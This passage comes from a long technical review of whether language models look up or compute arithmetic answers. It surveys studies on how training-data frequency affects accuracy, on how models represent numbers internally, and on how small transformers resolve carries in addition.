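This is a weak test of memorization, though, because it selects problems by accuracy. It therefore also removes problems the model reliably computes, and keeps problems the model recalls only some of the time.

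### Unit conversions and unnamed operations

Razeghi and colleagues also asked GPT-J to convert between units of time, as in "What is 24 hours in minutes?". This should be easier than general multiplication, because the multiplier is the same in every problem of a given conversion. They tested seven conversions, with 79 problems for minutes to seconds and 100 for each of the others. Their counts now included the unit. For the example above, they counted how often 24 occurs near "hours", and how often that pair occurs near the multiplier 60 or near the answer.

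In the preprint, GPT-J's accuracy at converting hours to minutes rose from 19.4% with two examples to 42.8% with sixteen, while the accuracy gap between frequent and rare pairs of number and unit grew from 58.0 to 80.1 points. The extra examples seem to have helped mostly on problems with frequent pairs. For converting years to months, accuracy also more than doubled, but the gap stayed at about 58 points.

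Any single gap from these tasks is weak evidence, because a tenth of 100 problems is only ten problems. For weeks to days, the preprint's gap fell from 70.6 points with eight examples to 22.1 with sixteen, while accuracy hardly changed (28.6% and 28.0%). The gaps also depend on the counting method. The two versions of the study report the same accuracies for every conversion but different gaps, so apparently only the counts changed. For decades to years with two examples, this changed the gap for number, unit and answer from 43.1 points to 20.0.

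Converting decades to years was the exception. With two examples, GPT-J solved 76.5% of these problems, and the preprint's gap for number and unit was 38.8 points. With four examples, accuracy rose to 96.7% and the gap fell to 2.9 points. With sixteen, GPT-J made no mistakes. The researchers suggest that the rule, appending a 0, is simple enough for the model to apply to any number, but they acknowledge that their counts may have missed the relevant statistic.

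The high accuracy only partly explains the small gap, because an accuracy of 96.7% still allowed a gap as large as 33 points. So GPT-J could apply a rule to both frequent and infrequent numbers, at least where the rule worked directly on the written digits.

In another task, the researchers replaced "plus" or "times" with "#", so that GPT-J had to infer the operation from the examples. In the preprint, its accuracy on addition was 7.8% with two examples and 26.2% with sixteen, compared with 88.6% when the prompt named the operation. With sixteen examples, the accuracy gap between frequent and rare first operands was 38.5 points, compared with 16.4 for ordinary addition.

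GPT-J could add these same numbers, so its main difficulty here must have been working out what "#" meant. Accuracy still depended on operand frequency, and more strongly. A performance gap can therefore come from a part of the task other than the arithmetic, which makes it harder to use as evidence about how a model adds.

### Model size and the course of training

The two GPT-Neo models were less accurate than GPT-J. Their correct answers were concentrated on frequent numbers, but frequency had a much smaller effect than in GPT-J. This may be because a model that solves very few problems cannot have a large gap in accuracy between frequent and rare numbers.

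In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) repeated the test to follow the gap through training. Their models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained every model on the same text in the same order and saved copies at regular intervals. For this test, they used the models trained on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. They kept the preprint's prompt and operand ranges, and for each saved copy they counted how often the first operand appeared in only the text used to train the model up to that point.

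The table gives the gap for multiplication, in points, with four examples in the prompt.

| Training step | 160M | 1.0B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

By the end of training, the largest model had a gap of 75.6 points, close to the preprint's 70.8 for GPT-J with four examples. The result therefore replicated on a new family of models, though with the same task and nearly the same training text.

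Biderman and colleagues describe a "phase change" after step 65,000, when accuracy starts to correlate with number frequency in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. Their multiplication results look more gradual, because the 12B model's accuracy gap between frequent and rare numbers was already 29.0 points at step 39,000 and 47.0 at step 65,000.

The accuracy gap between frequent and infrequent numbers starts near zero, because an untrained model solves nothing, and would return to zero if the model learned to solve every problem. The gap grew in the Pythia models because they learned to multiply frequent numbers first. The results don't show whether accuracy on infrequent numbers would have caught up with more training, so they don't establish that more training makes a model more dependent on frequency in general.

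#### Later studies with open training data

Several later studies that counted terms in open training data concern facts rather than arithmetic. Exact counts are possible for the OLMo models because the Allen Institute for AI has released all their training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared six saved copies of an OLMo model and found that the model recalled frequent facts more often than rare ones. The correlation appeared early in training and then strengthened, much as the multiplication gap did in Pythia.

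In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a different course of learning for questions such as which of two countries is larger. They trained small models (163 million parameters) on natural text mixed with correct comparisons. When comparisons made up 0.1% of the mixture, the models first tended to choose the country that appeared more often in the training text, then the one in a particular position in the question, and finally the larger one.

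The researchers then changed the training text so that all countries appeared about equally often. This greatly weakened the early preference for frequent names, and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. Razeghi and colleagues could not change the training text because they worked with models that were already trained.

Even late in training, the small models trained on unaltered text were more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent country. The same phases appeared in the same order in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, although a phase was missing for some models and tasks.

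The study shows that a frequency effect can shrink as a model learns a task and still not disappear, but the result doesn't transfer directly to arithmetic. In a comparison, a model can often answer correctly by choosing the more frequent name, because larger countries are mentioned more, but choosing the more frequent operand doesn't help with a sum.

### Common and rare functions

Operand frequency is not the only frequency that could matter. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) kept the numbers the same and varied how common the calculation was. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to apply one of two functions to a number:

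common: f(x) = (9/5)x + 32

rare: f(x) = (7/5)x + 31

Two functions each require one multiplication by a fraction and one addition. One converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so text on the internet contains many examples of it. The other has no special use and is rare. GPT-4 was right 33% of the time on the Celsius conversion and never on the other function.

The two functions give different outputs for the same inputs, and the outputs of the first might be easier to produce. The researchers therefore ran a second version in which the outputs matched and the inputs differed. GPT-3.5 scored 60% on the common function and 1% on the rare one, and GPT-4 scored 44% and 0%.

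Poor representations of rare numbers can't explain the first version, because the inputs were identical. If GPT-4 had been converting temperatures by multiplying and then adding, it should have solved at least some of the rare problems. It seems more likely to have relied on something specific to temperatures, such as stored pairs of Celsius and Fahrenheit values or a procedure learned for this conversion alone. Only stored pairs would be lookup, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

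In the same study's sorting tests, GPT-4's accuracy differed little between two orders that were about equally common in web text, and much more when one was far more common. A large sample of web text mentioned alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse. For numbers, the sample mentioned descending order about 1.5 times as often as ascending order, and GPT-4 was correct 80% of the time in descending order and 82% in ascending order.

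The follow-up paper *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated the comparison of common and rare tasks, including the linear functions, with OpenAI's o1. On the original test sets, five other models did much better on the common variants, while o1 did about equally well on both. o1 did show a difference when the researchers made one task harder by asking it to decode ciphers whose solutions were unlikely sentences. But o1 writes out a long chain of steps before answering, so its results provide little evidence about single-pass arithmetic.

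### Why accuracy no longer reveals a gap in short sums

Baeumel and colleagues measured accuracies of 98.5% to 100% on short sums in open models from 2024. At 98.5%, the accuracy gap between the most and least frequent tenths of numbers can be at most 15 points, and only if every error involves the least frequent tenth. At 99.8%, the gap can be at most 2 points, and at 100% it is zero however the model gets its answers.

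A frequency effect is even harder to detect when a model makes few errors. A model with 98.5% accuracy makes 15 errors in 1,000 sums. If frequency had no effect, each tenth of the sums would contain one or two of them, and a difference of two or three errors between the top and bottom tenths could easily be chance. GPT-J made around 590 errors on the preprint's 5,000 additions, so chance was much less of a concern.

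A gap near zero in a newer model is therefore not evidence that the model computes, because a model that had stored every sum of two numbers below 100 would have no gap either. Razeghi and colleagues suggested that a gap of zero might be necessary for a claim of reasoning but would not be sufficient, and added that the models of the time did not meet this condition. Newer models come close to meeting it on short sums simply because they make almost no mistakes.

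### Measures that could still show an effect

The probability a model gives to the correct answer is the most direct replacement for accuracy. A model that gives 95 a probability of 0.99 and one that gives it 0.55 both answer 36 + 59 correctly, but the second is much less certain. If operand frequency still matters, this probability should be lower for sums of numbers that are rare in the training text, even when every answer is right.

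A model may favour some answers because they are common in text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, GPT-4 decoded a simple letter-substitution cipher correctly 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the procedure was the same. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) found that, in almost all the models tested, the frequencies of the numbers in a text correlated with how well the model's probabilities matched the odds that the text implied. The correlation had opposite signs in base models and models tuned to follow instructions.

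A researcher could avoid much of this problem by comparing sums with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, as Stolfo and colleagues did for a different purpose. The answer's frequency is then the same for both sums, and only the operands differ. The test would also need a model with open training data. The calibration study had to estimate number frequencies from Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens, because the developers of the models it tested had not published details of their training data.

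Longer operands would bring accuracy down from the ceiling, but they make frequency hard to define. There are nine billion ten-digit numbers, and most probably never occur in a training text the size of the Pile, so they can't be ranked by frequency. It would be more practical to count how often the tokens the model splits each number into occur. Longer sums also bring longer carry chains and the alignment problems that Singh and Strouse found, so a test would have to hold these constant while varying frequency.

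Multiplication leaves more room for accuracy to vary with number frequency, especially if one scores each digit separately. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on between 6,480 and 64,800 multiplication problems. Both models got the first and last digits of the product right more than 95% of the time, but accuracy fell to about 10% in the middle digits, most sharply for longer numbers. A frequency effect that doesn't show in the outer digits could still show in the middle ones, unless accuracy there is too low for frequent and rare numbers to differ much.

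For models that write out their reasoning, the length of the reasoning may differ even when accuracy is nearly the same. On a task of forming acronyms, o1 was right 100% of the time on the common variant, which uses the first letters of words, and 99.9% of the time on a rare variant, but it used more tokens on the rare one.

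## What explains the frequency effect

GPT-J may have multiplied frequent numbers more accurately because it had stored more of their products, because it represented those numbers more precisely, or because those numbers made the question easier to interpret. Only the first explanation would mean that it was looking answers up.

### Three explanations and what they predict

Suppose the model stores answers as links such as "23 × 18 → 414", and each appearance of the problem in training strengthens the link. Of the three counts that Razeghi and colleagues used, the number of times an operand appears near the answer should then be the best predictor of accuracy. Among problems where this count is equal, how often 23 appears overall should make no difference.

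Frequency may instead improve how the model represents each number. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that rare numbers have noisy internal representations because the model has had fewer examples from which to learn their values. If so, the model would be more accurate on any calculation with a well-represented number, including calculations it has never seen. Accuracy should depend on how often each operand appears, not on how often the two appear together. The effect should also appear in other tasks that use the same numbers, such as saying which of two is larger.

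Finally, frequency may help the model recognise the task. It may more easily infer from the prompt that it should multiply if these numbers often appeared in multiplications in its training data. If so, some of its errors should be correct answers to a different question, such as 41 (23 + 18) for 23 × 18. The effect should also shrink when the prompt makes the operation obvious.

| Explanation | One operand | Both operands | Operand and answer |
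|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Matters only because frequent numbers appear in more problems | Matters if the text also gives the answer | Matters most |
| Better representations | Matters directly | Matters only because both numbers are frequent | Matters only because the numbers are frequent |
| Easier recognition | Matters if the number often appears with the operation | Matters if the two often appear in that operation | Matters if the text shows the whole calculation |

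GPT-J clearly had trouble recognizing the operation in some settings, such as additions without examples and problems that replaced "plus" with "#". But that doesn't explain the gap in ordinary multiplication well, because the prompt there contained the word "times" and two solved examples, and adding fourteen more examples hardly changed the gap.

### Why the count of one operand does not reveal stored answers

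The three counts are closely related. If numbers were scattered through text independently of one another, the number of times x and y appear near each other would be roughly

count(x, y) ≈ k × count(x) × count(y)

where k depends on the length of the text and on how close together the numbers have to be. Ranking pairs by their joint count would then be the same as ranking them by the product of their separate counts. Real text departs from this, for example in dates and multiplication tables, but a frequent number will still tend to have more neighbours of every kind.

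Because of this, a model with no stored products can show a gap on all three counts. Imagine a model that reads each operand correctly with a probability that depends on how frequent the number is, and multiplies perfectly whenever it has read both. Let the probability be 0.95 for the most frequent numbers, 0.55 for the least frequent and 0.75 on average. If the most frequent pairs consist of two very frequent numbers and the least frequent pairs of two very infrequent ones, then

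gap for one operand = (0.95 − 0.55) × 0.75 = 0.30

gap for both operands = 0.95² − 0.55² = 0.60

The model does not look up answers, but it still has a gap of 30 points for single operands and 60 points for pairs. A larger gap for pairs is therefore not a sign of stored answers.

A model that had only stored products would also show a gap for single operands if its training text contained more products of 24 than of 23, so this gap fits both accounts.

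GPT-J's gap in multiplication was largest when problems were ranked by how often an operand and the answer appear together, as one would expect if it stored answers. However, this count also rises with the frequency of the answer, and a model may favour common outputs when it is uncertain. To separate these explanations, one would compare problems whose operands and answers are equally frequent but appear together at different rates. Razeghi and colleagues ranked problems by one count at a time, so their results don't provide this comparison.

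### Size, roundness and tokenization

Frequent numbers also differ from infrequent ones in ways that could themselves affect accuracy. Razeghi and colleagues made no causal claim. They acknowledged that they might not have eliminated every confounder and recommended that later researchers intervene during training.

The most obvious confounder is size. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) analysed about six million mentions of integers in OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages, and found that frequency falls with size roughly as

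count(N) ∝ N^(−0.773)

By this rule, 10 appears about five and a half times as often as 90. Smaller numbers are also easier to multiply. With the school method, 12 × 3 takes two single-digit multiplications and no carrying, while 87 × 43 takes four and several carries. A model that used this method and made occasional errors would therefore be more accurate on frequent numbers even if frequency itself had no effect.

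*Embers of Autoregression* tried to separate the effects of size and frequency by asking GPT models to count the letters or words in a list. In every case, accuracy correlated more strongly with the frequency of the correct number than with its size. This suggests that size alone does not explain the differences in accuracy, but the number here is the answer rather than an operand, and counting a list is quite different from multiplying.

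The same study also compared a frequent number n with n − 2, n − 1, n + 1 and n + 2, so that the two groups had the same average size. This design would suit operands too. In multiplication, for example, one could compare problems that contain 50 with problems that contain 48, 49, 51 or 52.

That comparison would control for size but not for roundness, because numbers that are more frequent than their neighbours are often round. Round numbers make many calculations easier. For example, 50 × 7 is 5 × 7 with a 0 appended, and when adding, a number that ends in 0 can't start a carry in the units column. The difference between multiplying by 24 and by 23 is more informative, since they are almost the same size and neither is round. But this is a single pair that the researchers chose as an illustration, and because 24 is a common product while 23 is prime, they may differ in how often they appear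 in multiplications.

If a tokenizer merges common strings, as Singh and Strouse describe for GPT-3, a number's frequency also partly determines how many tokens the model has to read or write. Operands below 100 are probably common enough to be single tokens, but the products in the preprint run up to 4,950. A frequent product is more likely to be one token, which could change the difficulty of the problem even if the model has no stored link between operand and answer.

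### Evidence about stored answers

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared what language models predict with what their training text contains. They used the Pythia models and the Pile. For each task, they collected pairs of phrases with related meanings, one from a question and one from its answer, and estimated from the Pile

P(answer phrase | question phrase) = count of both together / count of the question phrase

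They then computed the rank correlation between these estimates and the probabilities the model gave to the answer phrases. A high correlation means that the model's preferences follow the statistics of the text, a pattern the researchers call distributional memorization. For the trivia questions in TriviaQA, the correlation exceeded 0.35 and grew with model size. For the grade-school arithmetic word problems in GSM8K, it was not significant for either Pythia or the OLMo models.

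This fits the view that arithmetic depends less on recall than trivia does, but it is weak evidence about sums. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, so the researchers were mostly studying models that could not do the task. The phrases also come from solutions written in ordinary language, and a model could have stored that 6 × 7 is 42 without its probabilities for such phrases following their frequencies in the Pile.

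Ruis, Mozes and colleagues looked for the training documents that influenced individual answers in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of an answer would change if a given document had been given more or less weight in training. They ranked five million documents by influence for two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model received 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, which it answered step by step. The smaller model's questions included two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7.

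For the 7B model, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the 35B model, the figures were 30% and zero. Documents that influenced the answer to one mathematical question also tended to influence answers to others of the same type, and many of them showed a method. For every question about the slope between two points, the 35B model's 100 most influential documents included at least one with a formula or code for the slope.

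For 13 of the 20 two-step arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found documents in the sample that contained the answer to a step but did not rank in the top 500. They conclude that the models apply procedures from similar documents rather than retrieve answers. The sample covered only part of the training data, but they think it unlikely that, for such simple arithmetic, the models rely on documents too rare to appear in it.

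The opposite problem seems more serious for very common sums. Thousands of documents may state that 7 − 4 = 3, so removing any one of them would change the model very little, even if it had memorized the fact from all of them. An obscure fact appears in fewer documents, so each one matters more. The study is therefore good evidence that these models do not copy arithmetic answers from a few particular documents, but it can't rule out that they memorized the answers to small, common sums.

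#### Removing directions linked to memorization

A more direct test is to impair a model's memory and check whether it can still do arithmetic. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this with OLMo-2 7B in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They split the weights of its MLPs into directions and estimated each direction's curvature, meaning how sharply the model's error grows when the weights move along it, averaged over many texts. This average is high for directions the model uses on many texts and low for a direction it uses to recall one memorized passage, because moving the weights along that direction greatly increases the error on that passage but barely affects it elsewhere.

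The researchers edited three late layers, keeping the highest-curvature directions that together made up 60% of the total curvature and removing the rest. The table shows how much of the original performance remained.

| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
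| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The mathematics tasks included adding and subtracting two-digit numbers. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model's solution matched the original model's until the last step, where it gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. On a harder benchmark, its accuracy fell from 23.4% to 15.8% in mathematics but stayed at about 26% in computer science, so the damage was fairly specific to calculation.

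Merullo and colleagues say that the model may have memorized arithmetic problems, or that precise calculation may need directions that little else uses. Most text contains no arithmetic, so even a perfect adding circuit could have low average curvature.

The edit damaged arithmetic less than recitation, but this does not show that the model computed its answers either. Among the factual questions, accuracy barely changed on the relations that the model had probably seen most often, but fell by 78% on naming a company's chief executive. A stored link can apparently survive the edit if training has reinforced it enough. It would help to know which two-digit sums the edited model got wrong. Losses on particular sums that are rare in the training text would point to stored answers, whereas losses on every sum with a rare operand would point to poor representations.

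### Evidence about representations

There is good evidence that frequency affects how a model represents facts. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as the one between a country and its capital in two OLMo models and GPT-J. For each relation, they asked whether a single linear formula could turn the model's representation of any subject s into its representation of the matching object o:

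o ≈ Ws + b

W is a table of weights and b is a list of numbers, both the same for every pair in the relation. To test a formula, the researchers used it to edit the representation of a subject and checked whether the model then named the object they intended. In the OLMo models, the success of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and objects appeared together in training. The correlation was 0.66 with subject frequency and 0.59 with object frequency.

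Formulas worked almost perfectly once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo 1B. In the OLMo models, where the researchers could examine saved copies from different stages of training, it made no difference how early the average pair reached this count.

So frequency can change a model's internal organisation as well as its accuracy. The study didn't cover arithmetic, though, and its strongest correlation may not hold there. A model can learn that Paris is the capital of France only from text that connects the two, so the joint count should matter most for such facts, but it could work out 36 + 59 without having seen those numbers together.

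The method might still be useful for newer models, which make too few errors on short sums for accuracy to show a frequency effect, because the effect may be easier to find in a model's representations than in its answers. The researchers trained a statistical model on OLMo to estimate how often a term had appeared in training, then applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates were within a factor of ten for 65% of the objects when it used the linear formulas, but for only 42% when it used GPT-J's accuracy and the probabilities GPT-J gave to the correct answers.

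#### The number line inside the model

In *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models* (presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML), Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues counted how often each integer from 0 to 10,000 appears in four training collections and measured how steeply frequency falls in each as the integers get larger. They then took nine models trained on these collections, projected their representations of numbers onto a line, and measured how tightly large numbers are packed together on it.

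Models with a less compressed line were more accurate at comparing numbers, and the line was less compressed when large numbers were relatively common in the training text. This is consistent with exposure making representations more precise. However, four collections give only four values for the steepness, and models trained on different collections may differ in many other ways.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* reports that a Llama and a Mistral model represent numbers on a nearly logarithmic scale. In the Llama layers where the pattern was clearest, a logarithmic scale explained 83–88% of the variation in the distances between numbers, compared with 14–32% for a linear scale. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from 10 to 11 is almost nine times the distance from 90 to 91, so larger numbers should be harder for the model to tell apart. The paper connects this with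 a theory that a system with limited precision represents the most common values most precisely.

Neither study explains why GPT-J multiplied 24 so much better than 23. Both describe a smooth relation between size and precision, so neighbouring numbers should be represented about equally precisely. Exact arithmetic also requires more than approximate size. Claude 3.5 Haiku found the last digit of 36 + 59 separately from its estimate of the sum, and a compressed number line would mainly affect the estimate. One could test whether frequent numbers have representations better suited to exact addition by training a probe for the last digit and comparing its accuracy on frequent and rare numbers of similar size.

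### Changing what the model sees

Changing the training text, as Chan and colleagues did with country names, is a stronger test than a correlation because it can show that exposure causes the difference. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) did this with arithmetic by removing one number entirely from the training problems.

The researchers trained small transformers on 10,000 additions and subtractions of two to four single digits, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. No training problem had 0 as an operand or as its whole answer, though the digit appeared in answers such as 10. The largest model had 124 million parameters, the size of the original GPT-2. The researchers had first trained some of the models on ordinary web text, and for one of these they removed numerals and mathematical symbols from the text.

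Every model learned the training problems, and none could solve problems with zero. The researchers then mixed problems with zero into the training set. With 64 of these problems, the model that had trained on text without numerals got more than 60% of the zero problems right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. A model with no language training needed about twice as many examples to reach the same accuracy.

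Here exposure to an operand clearly caused the improvement, and stored answers to whole problems can explain only a small part of it. There are 28,634 different expressions of this form that contain a 0, and the model saw only 64 examples. Those could have included many of the short expressions, but only about a quarter of the test problems had just two operands. The model must mostly have learned something about zero that it could use in new problems, which fits the idea that frequency improves how a model represents a number.

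Zeng and colleagues also removed each of the other digits in turn. The models did best when the missing digit was in the middle of the range and worst when it was 0 or 9. When the experiment was repeated in base 8, the hardest missing digits were 0 and 7, the ends of that range. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a model can place a missing 5 between its neighbours but has less information for placing a digit at either end of the range. As initial support, they found that the representations of middle digits resembled those of more digits than the representations of end digits did.

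A model that solves problems with a digit it has never seen as an operand can't be looking up the answers in a table of digit pairs, because the table would have no entries for that digit. Even when a researcher controls frequency completely, accuracy can differ greatly between two digits with the same lack of exposure, so frequency is not the only thing that affects accuracy.

The experiment is limited evidence about GPT-J. It compares no exposure with a little, whereas even the rarest of GPT-J's operands had appeared millions of times. Zero is also an unusual number. Most importantly, adding problems with zero increases exposure both to zero and to those particular problems, so the experiment does not measure how much stored answers contribute when a model has seen the same sums many times.

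To test whether the frequency effect comes from stored answers or only from the representations of the operands, one would have to vary how often a model sees particular sums while keeping the frequency of each operand fixed. For example, the training set could contain 2 + 3 and 4 + 5 a hundred times each, and 2 + 5 and 4 + 3 once each. Each operand then appears equally often in its position, and adding other sums could balance how often each answer appears. If the model stores answers, it should give the correct answer a higher probability on the sums it has seen a hundred times. If only the representations of the operands matter, this probability should be the same for the frequent and rare sums.

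*Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes software that could run such an experiment with small changes. The software trains small language models further on 57 of the 81 sums of two digits from 1 to 9, holds out the other 24, and measures the probability of every answer from 2 to 36. At present it repeats each training example the same number of times, and the manual reports no results. It can also teach a model a fixed false answer for each sum, or a rule such as "the sum plus 18". False answers would be useful because a pretrained model has already seen the true sums an unknown number of times, but has probably seen very few texts in which 2 + 3 is 23.

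## How small transformers trained on addition handle carries

Several researchers have studied carries in small transformers trained only on arithmetic. They control the training data and can test nearly all of a model's components because there are so few. They can also check a proposed mechanism by predicting which sums the model should get wrong. A model trained on ordinary text may add differently, so these studies mainly show what a transformer needs to carry correctly.

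### A one-layer model that fails on carry chains

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add five-digit numbers. Each digit was a separate token, and the model wrote the six digits of the answer from left to right. Training covered 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible problems, so the model can't have answered most new problems by recalling whole sums.

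The model Quirke and Barez studied computes each answer digit separately, one step before writing it. When they replaced its internal state at every position before the equals sign with an average, its answers hardly got worse, so it does the calculation from the equals sign onward.

At each step, the three heads read three columns: the one whose digit the model is working out and the two to its right. Number the columns from the right, and let t(i) be the total of the two digits in column i, without any incoming carry. The researchers' account of the model then amounts to ordinary column addition with this rule for the carry:

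carry into column i = 1 if t(i − 1) is 10 or more, or if t(i − 1) = 9 and t(i − 2) is 10 or more; otherwise 0

The farthest column has two relevant cases (it carries or it doesn't), the middle column has three (its digits sum to less than 9, exactly 9, or at least 10), and the digit's own column has ten, which makes 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez suggest that the MLP stores the right digit for each combination, but they did not test this. If so, the model uses a small table as part of a computation, much as column addition uses a table of digit pairs.

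Ablation supports the view that the heads perform different tasks. On sums without carries, replacing the output of the head that reads the digit's own column raised the loss, a measure of error, from 0.05 to 3.7. Replacing the output of either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08.

The model can add 45 and 55, where the carry crosses one column that sums to 9, but is unreliable on 445 + 555, where it crosses two. In 23447 + 14555 = 38002, the units sum to 12 and the tens and hundreds each sum to 9, so the carry travels from the units to the thousands. The model's carry rule for the thousands digit uses only the hundreds and tens columns. Since both sum to 9, the rule gives no carry, and the model outputs 7 instead of 8 for that digit. The other digits are right, so its answer is 37002.

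This rule also predicts how often the model should fail. It goes wrong whenever one column totals 10 or more and the next two to its left both total 9. In a five-digit sum such a chain can start in three places, so with random digits the expected error rate is

3 × 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0135

or 1.35%. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, later reported 12,621 errors per million additions for a one-layer model of this size, or 1.26%. If the test sums were random, this is close enough to suggest that long carry chains cause nearly all the errors.

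Having only one layer helps explain the failure. Attention comes before the MLP in each layer, so the heads in a one-layer model can copy digits from other positions but not results the MLP computed there. The model therefore can't resolve a carry once and pass it on, and has to recompute carries from the digits for every answer digit.

Quirke and colleagues found that including more carry chains in the training data made training faster but did not reduce the final loss. Using four or five heads in the single layer didn't help either, nor did giving the model extra positions between the question and the answer. The smallest model that succeeded had two layers with three heads each.

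*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) uses a similar breakdown of addition and claims that a transformer needs three digit pairs to calculate each answer digit. Three pairs are enough only when no carry crosses more than one column whose digits sum to nine.

### How a two-layer model resolves a carry

In its latest version, the study by Quirke and colleagues has the title *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*. It describes addition with four quantities for each column, where x and y are the column's two digits:

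- the digit sum, (x + y) mod 10
- the column's own carry, which is 1 if x + y is 10 or more and 0 otherwise
- the carry state, which is "carries" if x + y is 10 or more, "nine" if it is exactly 9, and "does not carry" if it is 8 or less
- the resolved carry, which is 1 if the state is "carries", or if the state is "nine" and the next column to the right has a resolved carry of 1, and 0 otherwise

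Each answer digit is the sum, mod 10, of the column's digits and the resolved carry from the column to its right. Some models compute both a column's own carry and its carry state, although the carry state already contains the carry.

The carry state suits a model that reads from left to right. When the model reaches the hundreds digit of the second number, it has both hundreds digits but not the second number's tens and units digits. If the hundreds digits total 9, whether the column carries depends on those later digits. The model can record the total of 9 and determine the carry after reading them.

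The table applies these definitions to 23447 + 14555, the sum that defeats the one-layer rule.

| Column | Digits | Digit sum | Carry state | Resolved carry | Carry received | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-thousands | 2 + 1 | 3 | does not carry | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Thousands | 3 + 4 | 7 | does not carry | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Hundreds | 4 + 5 | 9 | nine | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tens | 4 + 5 | 9 | nine | 1 | 1 | 0 |
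| Units | 7 + 5 | 2 | carries | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Quirke and colleagues worked out the order of these steps for one five-digit model. Their account implies that, on this sum, the model records that the hundreds digits sum to nine when it reaches the hundreds digit of 14555, and does the same for the tens one token later. At the final 5, it can compute that the units carry, so it resolves the carry out of the tens as 1.

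At the equals sign, the model computes that neither of the two leading columns carries, so it writes 0 rather than 1 as the answer's first digit. It then writes 3, which needs no carry. For the thousands digit, it combines the hundreds column's sum of 9 with the carry from the tens to get a carry of 1, adds this to the digit sum of 7, and writes 8.

To write the hundreds digit, the model needs the carry out of the tens column, which it has already calculated. Activation patching showed that it recalculates the carry from the tens digits alone and uses the earlier value only if the two disagree. They disagree here because 4 + 5 does not carry by itself, but the earlier value indicates a carry. The model therefore uses the earlier value and writes 0. The researchers suggest that it learned the simple calculation early in training and the correction for carry chains later.

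The last two digits are easy to compute. The units digit, 2, depends only on the sum of the units column, and the tens digit changes from 9 to 0 when the carry produced in that column is added.

Attention in the second layer can carry information about a resolved carry from one position to another by reading results that the first layer computed at earlier positions. A one-layer model lacks this step. In a sample model, heads and MLPs active before the equals sign often affected several answer digits, while those active after it affected only the next digit.

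The evidence for these steps varies. For several heads, the outputs fell into three clusters that matched the three carry states, and ablation showed which answer digits each component affected. But the researchers had no comparable way to interpret the MLPs' outputs, so they sometimes credited a step to a head and an MLP together. They note that slightly different versions of some steps would fit the results equally well. They ran the procedure as an ordinary program on a million additions without error, which shows that the procedure is correct but not that the model follows it.

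#### What the accurate models share

The latest version reports on 29 accurate models. Two only subtract, and the other 27 either add or do both. All 27 perform the same basic set of sub-tasks, although the most detailed causal tests covered only four models.

Models that use the same procedure can arrange its parts differently. They compute the carry states in different orders, sometimes compute one twice, and may split a digit sum between two heads. Two five-digit models trained from the same random seed for different lengths of time used 30 and 22 heads, counting a head once for every position where it mattered. So a carry head found in one place in one model may not be in the same place in another.

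Most of the two-layer addition models made no errors in a million test sums. That is strong evidence of accuracy for five-digit addition but weaker evidence for ten-digit addition, because a million random ten-digit sums would contain only about two carries that pass through six or more consecutive columns whose digits sum to nine. Quirke and colleagues therefore also tested sums built by hand to cover the rare cases. Two-layer models don't always learn to carry reliably. One trained on 14-digit numbers made 199 errors per million sums, while one trained on 15-digit numbers made 10.

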